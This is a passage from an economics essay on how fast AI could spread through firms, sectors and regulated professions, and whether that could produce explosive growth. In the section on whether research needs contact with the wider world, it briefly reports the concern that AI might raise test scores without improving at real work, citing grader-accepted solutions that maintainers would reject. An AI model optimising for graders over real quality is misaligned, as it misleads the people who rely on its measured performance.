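If a rollout would otherwise take 30 years, and AI does 80% of the integration work 50 times faster, the rollout takes about 6.5 years. The human steps take six years and AI's share takes less than six months, so even an infinitely fast AI would shorten the rollout by only a few more months.

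The table shows how long the same 30-year rollout would take under other assumptions.

| Share of the old time that people still need | AI 5 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 11 years | 6.5 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 8 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 6 years | 11 months | 4 months |

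Once AI is 50 times faster, cutting the human share of adoption work from 20% to 10% saves three years, while making the AI even faster saves at most half a year.

People can still do a fairly large share of the work of adoption without ruling out explosive growth. In the earlier calculations, growth from a tenfold gain in output reached 30% a year at its peak if AI went from 10% to 90% of tasks within about 12 years. With AI that works 50 times faster, a 30-year rollout would shrink to 12 years even if the steps left to people took 39% of the original 30 years. A hundredfold gain allows a 22-year rollout, so people's steps could take up to about 73%.

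But the fraction h has to measure calendar time, not hours of work, because AI that can do 80% of the work may not remove 80% of the delay. Suppose a hospital project takes 18 months, 12 of which are spent waiting for a committee that rarely meets. The committee accounts for two-thirds of the time, even though the 50 hours it puts in are a small share of the work. If every project were like this, AI that did the rest of the work 50 times faster would cut a 30-year rollout only to about 20 years.

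The human steps could also get slower as AI gets faster. If a rollout takes 6.5 years instead of 30, lawyers, auditors and regulators will get more than four times as many cases a year. Unless they hire more people or simplify their procedures, a backlog will build up. People may also have to check the agents' work. If checking takes a tenth of the time that work took before AI, the rollout will take nearly nine years instead of 6.5.

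Other changes would shorten the human steps. Firms could skip some of their buying procedures, as some of Anthropic's customers have, and a single security review of an agent could serve a thousand companies that want to use it in the same way. If such changes halved the time the human steps take, the rollout would take about 3.5 years.

The same arithmetic limits how far AI can raise a cap on long-run growth. In the earlier equations, φ is the speed of adoption. If the steps people do always take 20% of the original adoption time, adoption can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. That would raise φ from 0.05 to 0.25. Under the logistic equation, the cap on growth would rise from 5% to 25% a year. If the frontier advances only in proportion to use, growth would rise from 10% to about 18%. AI could remove these caps only if the human steps kept taking less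 and less time.

### Rewriting old software

Old software is one obstacle to installing new technology, and AI agents can do much of the work of replacing it. Suppose a company wants to move a 400,000-line program into a newer programming language. The project would take people a year, including two months for a security review. Now suppose AI agents, supervised by one engineer, do the other ten months' work in two weeks.

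The project would then take two and a half months, two of them for the security review. Even an agent that did its work instantly would save only another two weeks.

The engineer could not check the new program line by line. Even without sleep, the two weeks would allow only about three seconds a line, so the company would have to rely heavily on automated checks.

Even so, this is an easy case for AI. The old program shows exactly what the new one has to do, and a computer can compare the two thousands of times a day. The agents can read everything they need as text. The company owns the software, so it doesn't have to persuade a customer or apply to a regulator. Persuasion and approval take much of the time in Amodei's account of selling to large companies.

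### Hospitals, banks and ministries

The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with organisations that help firms adopt AI. The obstacles they describe include uncertain returns, poor data, a shortage of AI skills, unclear regulation, and managers who struggle to see what AI could do for them or how much the business would have to change.

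AI agents could plausibly do much of the work on data and skills, by cleaning up records, connecting systems and teaching staff. They could also build a trial version cheaply, so managers could see what it does. But they can't make a regulator settle an unclear rule, and they can't decide who will answer for mistakes. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) argues that AI projects remain pilots until an institution clearly takes on that responsibility.

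Of the three kinds of organisation, a bank probably has the most to gain from AI that rewrites software. Old code is much of what slows it down, and Amodei says big financial companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology. But a bank can't stop taking payments while it changes systems. If it runs the old and new versions side by side until both have closed a full year's accounts, the changeover takes at least a year, however quickly an agent writes the code.

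A hospital that wants to test a new tool on real cases has to wait for patients. If it treats 20 sepsis cases a month, checking a sepsis tool on 200 cases takes ten months, even if an agent built the tool in an afternoon. Ten such hospitals could finish in one month by pooling their results, so cooperation would help more than a faster agent. New treatments take longer because they also have to be manufactured and delivered. Amodei gives the example of the Covid vaccine, which took a year and a half to reach everyone.

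In a government ministry, the slow steps may be a yearly budget, a formal tender or a change in the law. An agent could draft all the documents in a day, but the ministry would still have to wait for the vote on the budget or the law. A ministry also has no competitor to take over its work if it waits, so it faces less of the pressure that Patel and Second Thoughts describe.

Because of these differences, a single figure for the human share would be misleading. Suppose the steps left to people make up 5% of the original rollout time in software and 50% in hospitals. If AI does the rest 50 times faster, a 30-year rollout would take about two years in software and about 15 in hospitals.

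## Can an automated sector grow explosively while the wider economy lags?

If AI can spread through the software industry in two years but takes fifteen years to spread through hospitals, some industries will get far ahead of others. A fast enough industry could make total output grow explosively even if most firms barely changed. This would depend on how much people spend on the industry's products and whether the industry can expand without waiting for slow suppliers and customers.

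### A small sector that doubles every year

Suppose an automated sector produces 1% of an economy's output and doubles every year, while the other 99% grows at 2%. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output:

g = s · g_F + (1 − s) · g_R

Here s is the fast sector's share of the economy, g_F is its growth rate and g_R is the growth rate of the rest of the economy. At first the fast sector adds only one percentage point to total growth, which is about 3%. If prices stay constant, the fast sector's share reaches 7% after three years, when total growth is 9%, and 23% after five years, when total growth is 24%. Total growth passes 30% after six years, while the rest of the economy still grows at 2%.

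But a sector that doubles its output every year usually has to cut its prices to sell it all. If the price halves each time the volume doubles, people spend no more on the sector than before. Its share stays at about 1%, and total growth stays near 3% however long the doubling continues.

How far the price has to fall depends on the elasticity of substitution between the fast sector's products and everything else. The table uses each year's starting shares as weights.

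| Elasticity | Yearly change in relative price | Growth at first | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 3% | 9% | 24% | 90% |
| 2 | −29% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 1 | −49% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | −74% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With an elasticity of one half, the automated sector produces about a thousand times as much after ten years as it did at the start, but it adds almost nothing to economic growth.

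### Why GDP weights by spending

To combine products as different as computing and haircuts into GDP, statisticians weight each one by what people spend on it. The price shows roughly what buyers would give up to get one more unit. A company that already has a thousand AI-written market reports will pay very little for the next thousand, so those add little to GDP. If statisticians still valued computing at 1970s prices, a single modern phone would be counted as worth a fortune, and measured GDP would have grown explosively decades ago.

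This method leaves out some benefits, because many people would have paid far more than the price. A sector can therefore change people's lives while remaining a small part of measured output.

Computers are the best example of a fast sector in a slow economy. Jones and Tonetti report that TFP in the American computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, which multiplied it by more than 40. TFP in private business as a whole has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. The share of business income that went to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity below one predicts a falling share.

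In their model, better machines raise TFP in proportion to the share of income that goes to machines. This is one reason growth accelerates so slowly in their main simulation, which continues past patterns of automation. This acceleration makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060.

The computer data are weaker evidence about AI that takes over new tasks. A faster computer mostly does the same tasks better, and people soon have enough of what those tasks produce. When AI replaces workers, firms can also spend on AI some of the money that now goes to wages, which have averaged about 65% of business income. AI's share of that income could keep rising for as long as it keeps taking over more work.

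### How large is the AI industry?

Spending on AI has risen steeply so far. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

That $105 billion equals about 0.3% of US output. The companies contribute less than that, because they spend much of their revenue on computing from other firms and some of their customers are abroad. Carollo and colleagues still find that firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

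Customers have so far responded to cheaper AI by spending more on it. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If the price of a given capability fell by two-thirds in a year when revenue tripled, the volume sold rose ninefold. That would match a price elasticity of demand of two, though some of the increase must come from people discovering AI or from models gaining new abilities. Computers' share of income also rose in the late 1990s, but it began to fall shortly afterward.

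If sales kept tripling every year, they would reach a quarter of today's US output in four years. Growth has already become less even. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

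In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is eight times the two companies' combined revenue, although data centres also serve many other customers.

Furman estimates that the boom in data-centre construction has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. The accompanying stock-market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures leave out any gains from using AI and understate the effect on world output, which includes the chips and servers that other countries make for American data centres.

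### What the sector would have to supply for itself

An automated sector could escape the wider economy's lag completely only if it supplied its own chips, power, buildings and machines, had a way to pay for them, and had a use for its output. Today's AI companies buy nearly all of these inputs from other firms.

A few specialised manufacturers make the most advanced chips, and they have strong reasons to expand. Slow AI adoption by ordinary firms does not directly hold these chipmakers back, but new factories take years to build. Carollo and colleagues report that the prices of memory chips and some other data-centre parts have risen because demand has exceeded production capacity.

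The need for electricity makes the sector more dependent on slow institutions. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a 200-megawatt campus that would use as much electricity as 170,000 average American homes. The campus would need its own substations and high-voltage lines, so the developer would have to work with utilities and get permits.

The extra power infrastructure costs about $0.4 billion of the campus's $8.2 billion total, so tripling that spending would raise the total cost by only about 10%. A developer can therefore offer enough to attract suppliers and outbid other users, but paying more cannot always shorten a wait for approval. Generating power on site can avoid some of the wait, though the generators may need permits too.

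Outbidding other users also has a limit. If AI used 5% of a country's electricity and doubled its use every year, it would need all of today's supply in a little over four years.

**Buildings and machines.** The AI industry can draw builders and materials away from other projects. Furman finds that construction of American business premises other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for costs, and that factory construction fell by 22%. AI may not account for all of this decline, but it shows that a booming sector can expand while the rest of the economy builds less. The sector cannot keep growing this way once other projects have few builders and materials left to give up.

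An automated sector would depend much less on the wider economy if its machines could build and maintain more machines. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automated production would raise growth dramatically for this reason, even without automated research. AI companies are not close to being this self-sufficient, because people still build and maintain their data centres.

Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It should pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, exceed the cash their businesses generate. The industry therefore increasingly depends on lenders and outside investors.

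By a rough calculation, the sector would have to earn about $46 billion a year per gigawatt, after running costs, to double its capacity every year without outside money. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, of which about two-thirds is computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, replacing it costs about $5.5 billion a year. Growing by 30% a year would require earnings of about $18 billion per gigawatt, while earnings of $10 billion would allow growth of only 11%. Useful computing would grow faster than these rates, because new chips do more work for the same money and power.

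If an automated sector sells to other firms, its revenue depends on how quickly those firms adopt AI. It could instead use its AI and machines to produce more of both. The new machines would count as investment in GDP, so the sector could become large before it had many customers. But investors will usually fund this expansion only if they expect someone to buy the final products eventually.

### Research inside AI companies

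AI companies depend least on other firms' adoption when they use AI for their own research, because they don't need to sell it to a hospital or wait for a customer's lawyers to approve it.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a wide 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The estimate falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models, as Bot Mutiny explains in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

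METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Even research of this kind requires buying equipment, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double overall progress. This is partly because software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, and because ideas get harder to find.

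The limited supply of chips matters more in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, where Tadepalli (2026) uses the formula

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 · (research computing)^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much research labour makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, a company also needs ten times the computing power. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add computing power as its researchers became faster, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Anthropic would then have depended on its chip suppliers for much of the speed-up.

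The acceleration could also be a one-off. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later. Progress would then stay at the new pace instead of accelerating further.

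The break is even sharper in OpenAI's data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

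The less dramatic explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again. Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

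Faster research progress does not enter GDP directly, because statisticians value a company's in-house research at roughly what it costs. If AI makes Anthropic's research ten times as productive on the same budget, measured output does not change until the company sells more or spends more.

### Can research-driven growth sustain itself?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

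A simplified example shows how better software and more chips can together accelerate progress when better software alone would not. Suppose each doubling of research effort improves AI software enough to increase research effort by another 0.7 of a doubling. The next round adds 0.49 of a doubling, then 0.34, and so on. Including the first doubling, the total levels off at about 3.3 doublings, a tenfold gain. Now suppose better AI also brings in money for more chips, which adds 0.4 of a doubling for each doubling in the previous round. Each round is then 1.1 times as large as the last, so progress accelerates.

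In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and takes over 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This implies that the rest of the economy could lag far behind without preventing explosive growth.

Their result holds under bottlenecks only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The same condition determined whether the S-shaped rollouts discussed earlier ended in explosive growth. The simulation is also simple, and they calibrated it to trends in AI progress, not to records of firms buying chips or connecting data centres to the grid. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues say that a boost to the wider economy may follow if AI is used throughout it.

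Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself:

| Source of feedback | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| Better AI software | About 50% |
| Better chip designs and technology | About 65% |
| Producing more chips | About 80% |

A company can improve its software inside a data centre it already has, but producing more chips requires factories, power and machines. If Forethought's odds are about right, feedback from software improvements alone is the least likely to sustain itself, so the sector most likely to keep accelerating is one that still has to deal with construction firms, utilities and permits.

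### Does research need contact with the wider world?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI research cannot produce broad abilities from inside a data centre. AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most jobs there is no record to practise on. The internet contains a lot of working code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice, not examples of the work itself.

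Learning more efficiently from data does not help if the data do not exist. Simulations may not help either, because nobody can simulate customers' preferences before finding out what they are. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, so an isolated AI might keep raising its test scores without becoming better at real work. Reed gives an example from programming, where software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts.

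This is a stronger version of the earlier argument that progress at the frontier depends on use, and it would make full separation impossible in most fields. The evidence of faster research does not refute it, because METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where companies can measure success without customers. Carollo and colleagues' examples of AI speeding up research include the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics also fits Reed's view, because an AI system can check a proof without asking a customer.

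The argument is weaker against AI that learns on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have many customers, and they could work with a fairly small number of them to develop a learning method that worked elsewhere. That would require some deployment, but not adoption by most of the economy.

Reed also suggests that AI companies could enter other industries themselves, one at a time. A company that ran its own engineering firm would get practice data without persuading existing firms to share it. It would also gain customers who want finished products and don't care how much AI went into them.

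### How far ahead could the sector get?

AI research can already advance faster than other firms adopt its results, and the industry can expand for some years on investors' money and resources drawn from other sectors. But it still depends on the wider economy, including utilities for power, suppliers of imported equipment and ordinary customers. In the near term, the sector's abilities will therefore most likely advance quickly while its share of measured output remains modest.

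To dominate output, the automated sector would have to sell things that people now buy from industries that are slow to adopt AI, such as buildings, medical care and transport. It could do this by supplying those industries with cheap AI or by replacing the firms in them. Either way, explosive growth would not require most existing firms to reorganise.

The share of the economy that remained closed to the new sector would still matter. Suppose AI-run firms already receive 60% of spending and double their output every year, while the other 40% of the economy grows at 2%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, total growth stays at about 60% a year or a little less. If it is one half, growth falls from 44% in the first year to 30% in the second, 18% in the third and below 7% by the fifth, because people would by then have plenty of what the fast firms make and would spend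 most of their money on the rest.

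## Can rules or weak competition keep adoption incomplete for good?

Part of the economy could stay closed to AI because the law reserves some work for people, customers have no other supplier, or workers or buyers refuse to use it. Whether these obstacles delay growth or cap it depends on how much of the economy they cover and how long they last under pressure to remove them.

### Who can keep AI out?

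Professional licensing can reserve a whole service for human workers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but not to make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. If therapists spend 60% of their working hours with clients, AI that did all their other work could raise the number of sessions by at most two-thirds.

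Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). But California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Utah loosened its rules for medicine in January 2026, when it became the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Officials used a programme that lets them waive laws for promising AI. In April the state's medical licensing board asked them to stop the trial, and they refused.

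The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October four companies were running pilots in Utah and two large health systems had signed on.

Other laws let AI do the work but require a person to make the decision. Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* summarises a bill in the US House of Representatives under which a licensed health professional would have to decide any denial of an insurance claim that involves medical judgement. The professional would have to evaluate the patient independently, without presuming that the AI was right. That would take much more time than a signature. But the requirement applies to denials, so insurers could still let AI approve claims.

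Without such a rule, insurers have adopted AI quickly. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly to check whether treatments qualified for coverage.

Liability makes AI more expensive to deploy but doesn't forbid it. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the car's driver-assistance system was on. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If driverless taxis were no safer and every death cost the operator as much as that verdict, damages would come to about $3 a mile, enough to ruin most taxi services. At a tenth of that death rate, damages would be about 30 cents a mile, or about one cent if each death cost $10 million instead. Liability therefore holds back unreliable AI much more than reliable AI, and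 its effect should shrink as AI gets safer.

A public monopoly can adopt new technology slowly without losing customers, so change may take decades, but it can still happen. Airlines, for example, can't switch to a rival air traffic control service. In June 2025 the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration told Congress that a planned new system would do away with floppy disks and paper strips, about 20 years after most offices stopped using floppy disks. The next month, Congress approved $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control.

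Workers and customers can also refuse AI where no law restricts it. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. Employers can then bargain again, so the contract only delays automation unless the union wins the same terms every time.

Customers may refuse machines for longer. Samuel Hammond points out in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earned an average of $17.47 an hour plus tips and benefits. As people get richer, they can afford to pay other people to serve them, and customers who are paying for human company will not switch to a machine because it is cheaper.

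### Nuclear power and smuggled machines

Nuclear power shows that a technology can work and still stall for decades. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear reactors by 1990, less than 20 years after it began building them on a large scale. But worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%. Germany's share fell from about 30% in the late 1990s to zero in 2023. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% never to switch on a reactor their country had finished building.

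Public fear was one reason nuclear power fell short, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Another was cost, which rose as regulators tightened safety rules during construction and long delays added interest. Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original budget, and were about seven years late. Coal and gas plants were often cheaper anyway, so regulation explains only part of the shortfall.

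Countries could also refuse nuclear power without giving up much income. Americans spend about 2% of GDP on electricity, so even free electricity would have directly saved them only about that much. If AI could raise output tenfold, a country that refused it would give up 90% of its potential output.

That difference is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control than like nuclear energy regulation. Arms agreements haven't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, because the military advantage is so large.

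They also point to Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Skilled workers left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had learned the textile trade in an English mill, sailed for America in 1789 and soon helped to build a water-powered cotton mill in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

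The British case is better evidence about export controls than about rules such as the Illinois law. Britain was trying to stop foreigners who badly wanted the machines and lived outside its control, and Slater could carry the design of a mill abroad in his head. A state that bans AI therapy has to police only the services offered to its own residents, and a hospital can't easily hide how it treats its patients.

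Each domestic rule, taken alone, also looks more like the nuclear case. Banning AI therapists costs a country a tiny part of its income, so there may be little pressure to repeal the ban. A country could keep a hundred such rules and end up with a large part of its economy closed to AI.

### How quickly can competitors replace slow firms?

If an AI-based firm can produce the same thing at half the cost, its slower rivals have to copy it or lose their customers. How long this takes depends partly on how quickly customers switch firms.

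New American firms employ only about 2% of private-sector workers in their first year, and about half of new businesses close within five years. But established firms also gain and lose business, and workplaces that shrink or close cut about 11% of private-sector jobs in a typical year. The table shows how long firms built around AI would take to replace old firms if they took over a fixed share of the old firms' remaining business each year.

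| Share of old firms' business lost each year | Years until AI-based firms have half | Years to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 109 |
| 5% | 14 | 43 |
| 11% | 6 | 19 |
| 17% | 4 | 12 |

The 2% row roughly describes an economy in which every new firm is built around AI and existing firms don't change. The 11% row assumes that every job lost at an old firm goes to an AI-based one. Turnover today is far from that, since most business moves between similar firms. Even that pace would be too slow for a tenfold gain to produce explosive growth, which required a rollout of about 12 years in the earlier calculations.

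A big enough advantage can greatly speed up turnover among firms. Blockbuster had about 9,000 video-rental shops in 2004 and filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Old firms can also respond by adopting AI themselves, so competition spreads AI faster than replacement alone would.

Neither threat puts much pressure on courts, police forces, state schools or water networks, because their users usually can't go elsewhere. Hospitals face some competition, but about 35 American states require official permission to open or expand certain health facilities. Licensing also weakens the threat from newcomers. About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and a start-up that has to employ the same licensed people for the same tasks has little advantage over an existing firm.

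**Competition between countries.** Suppose half of the world economy adopts AI and grows at 30% a year, while the other half bans it and grows at 2%. After ten years, the adopters' output is about 11 times that of the others. World growth rises from 16% to 28% over that time because the adopters make up a growing share of world output. National bans can therefore cap growth in the countries that keep them, but they can't cap world growth for long unless they cover nearly every large economy.

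### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation may delay AI's economic impact but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. Their main reason is that restrictions would have to hold for decades, possibly worldwide, while the reward for breaking them kept growing.

Restrictions on training AI would also get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Researchers have estimated that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. If that trend applied to all AI, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost between about $100,000 and $5.5 million in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more organisations could then afford to train one, and a government that can keep track of a few giant data centres might be unable to track them all.

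This argument is weaker against restrictions on using AI, because cheap training doesn't help a clinic that would lose its licence if it let a chatbot treat patients. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that regulation could create bottlenecks, for example by banning unsupervised AI in hospitals and courtrooms. They answer mainly that the money at stake would create strong pressure to remove or evade such bans. They admit that there is little historical evidence either way, because almost no earlier technology could have raised output tenfold.

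Hammond doubts that existing institutions could cope with such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu had noted that China sustained growth of about 10% a year, but Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower level. Hammond compares speeding up growth in a rich economy to accelerating a car that is already moving. Passengers can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could kill them. Hammond argues that if growth did break through the regulatory obstacles, it would mean "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime.

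The objection is most convincing where growth needs land. An economy that grows at 30% a year for ten years becomes almost 14 times as large. Even if most of that growth used no extra space, it would probably require many new factories, power lines and mines, and people living nearby have legal rights to oppose them.

But institutions can change too. Utah's officials waived the prescription rules without a revolution, though routine refills are a much easier case than taking people's land. Hammond's own forecast is closer to flattening than to a cap on output. Hammond expects a series of S-curves that together raise growth temporarily, possibly dramatically, though probably never to 30% for long, and eventually lead to an "absurdly high" standard of living.

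Some economists think institutions matter more to growth than the number of workers or machines. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if this is true, adding billions of AI workers might raise growth less than the standard models predict.

### Slowing AI down on purpose

The barriers discussed so far affect the use of existing AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, proposed slowing AI development itself and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so. It argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

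Two months later, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI's abilities, adding that "progress will still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In a follow-up, he proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build later ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still opposes a pause in AI development. Both proposals are for delay, since he wants to gain time for safety work and then continue.

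A single pause may gain very little time. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Using its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

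A repeated wait has more effect. In the same model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved AI model, starting in January 2027, postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The uncertainty is large, but even the longer delay is short compared with the years that firms and governments may take to adopt AI.

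Competition limits how long one company or country can wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

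Growth would respond gradually to such a delay, because firms could keep adopting existing AI. In the earlier Nelson–Phelps example, the frontier grows at 30% a year and the technology in use is a seventh as advanced. If the frontier stopped for a year, growth would fall to about 22% by the end of that year. Once the frontier resumed growing, the economy's growth would climb back to 30%, but the economy would end up a year behind its original path.

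### Which barriers could last?

A barrier is likely to be temporary if the people it harms can get around it or remove it. Liability falls as AI gets safer, and labour contracts expire. A licensing rule that only one state or country keeps has less effect if its residents can get the service elsewhere. Slow public monopolies may resist adoption for decades, but governments can replace old equipment without giving up control of the service.

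Rules that limit AI use are more likely to last where people want a human for reasons mostly unrelated to how well AI performs. A defendant may prefer a human jury even if an AI system would reach more accurate verdicts, and no competitor can offer a cheaper trial. Voters may also want humans to write their laws. Such work is a small part of the economy today, but it could limit growth if other work had to wait for those decisions.

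A large and lasting cap is most plausible in health care and education. Both have licensing, public funding and weak competition, and many patients and parents will want a person in charge. Health care alone accounts for about 18% of American spending. A ban on AI in a few services would leave room for enormous growth elsewhere. But in the earlier calculations, growth stayed below the explosive threshold even when the rollout stopped at 90% of tasks.

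These rules might not feel more expensive as the economy grew. Suppose that everyone's income rises tenfold, including therapists' pay. A $150 session would cost $1,500 but take up the same share of a client's income. Voters could keep the ban without finding therapy any harder to afford, even if an AI therapist would cost almost nothing. Pressure to repeal the ban would be much stronger if most of the gains went to the owners of AI and ordinary incomes rose less than the price of therapy.

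## What do growth models and forecasters say when adoption is included?

In a growth model, licensing laws, slow reorganisation and overworked reviewers all mean that AI does less of the work it is capable of doing. Several well-known models leave out this gap and calculate growth directly from what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues include adoption as a separate parameter, so we can vary it while holding AI capability fixed.

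### How much adoption matters by 2030

Their model covers the United States up to 2030 and splits AI's effect into three parts. The first, m, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. Diffusion, d, is how often people or firms actually use AI when one of those tasks comes up. The last, a, is the gain in productivity each time they do, expressed as a logarithm. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity by

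0.6 · m · d · a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. Because the terms multiply, halving diffusion halves the gain, however good the AI is.

For mid-2026, they set m at 0.14 and d at 0.10, which means AI was doing about 1.4% of the economy's work. The diffusion figure is partly a judgement. They started from the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey, but chose a lower number because those firms use it so lightly.

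The paper has three scenarios for 2030, with no probabilities attached.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per use, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
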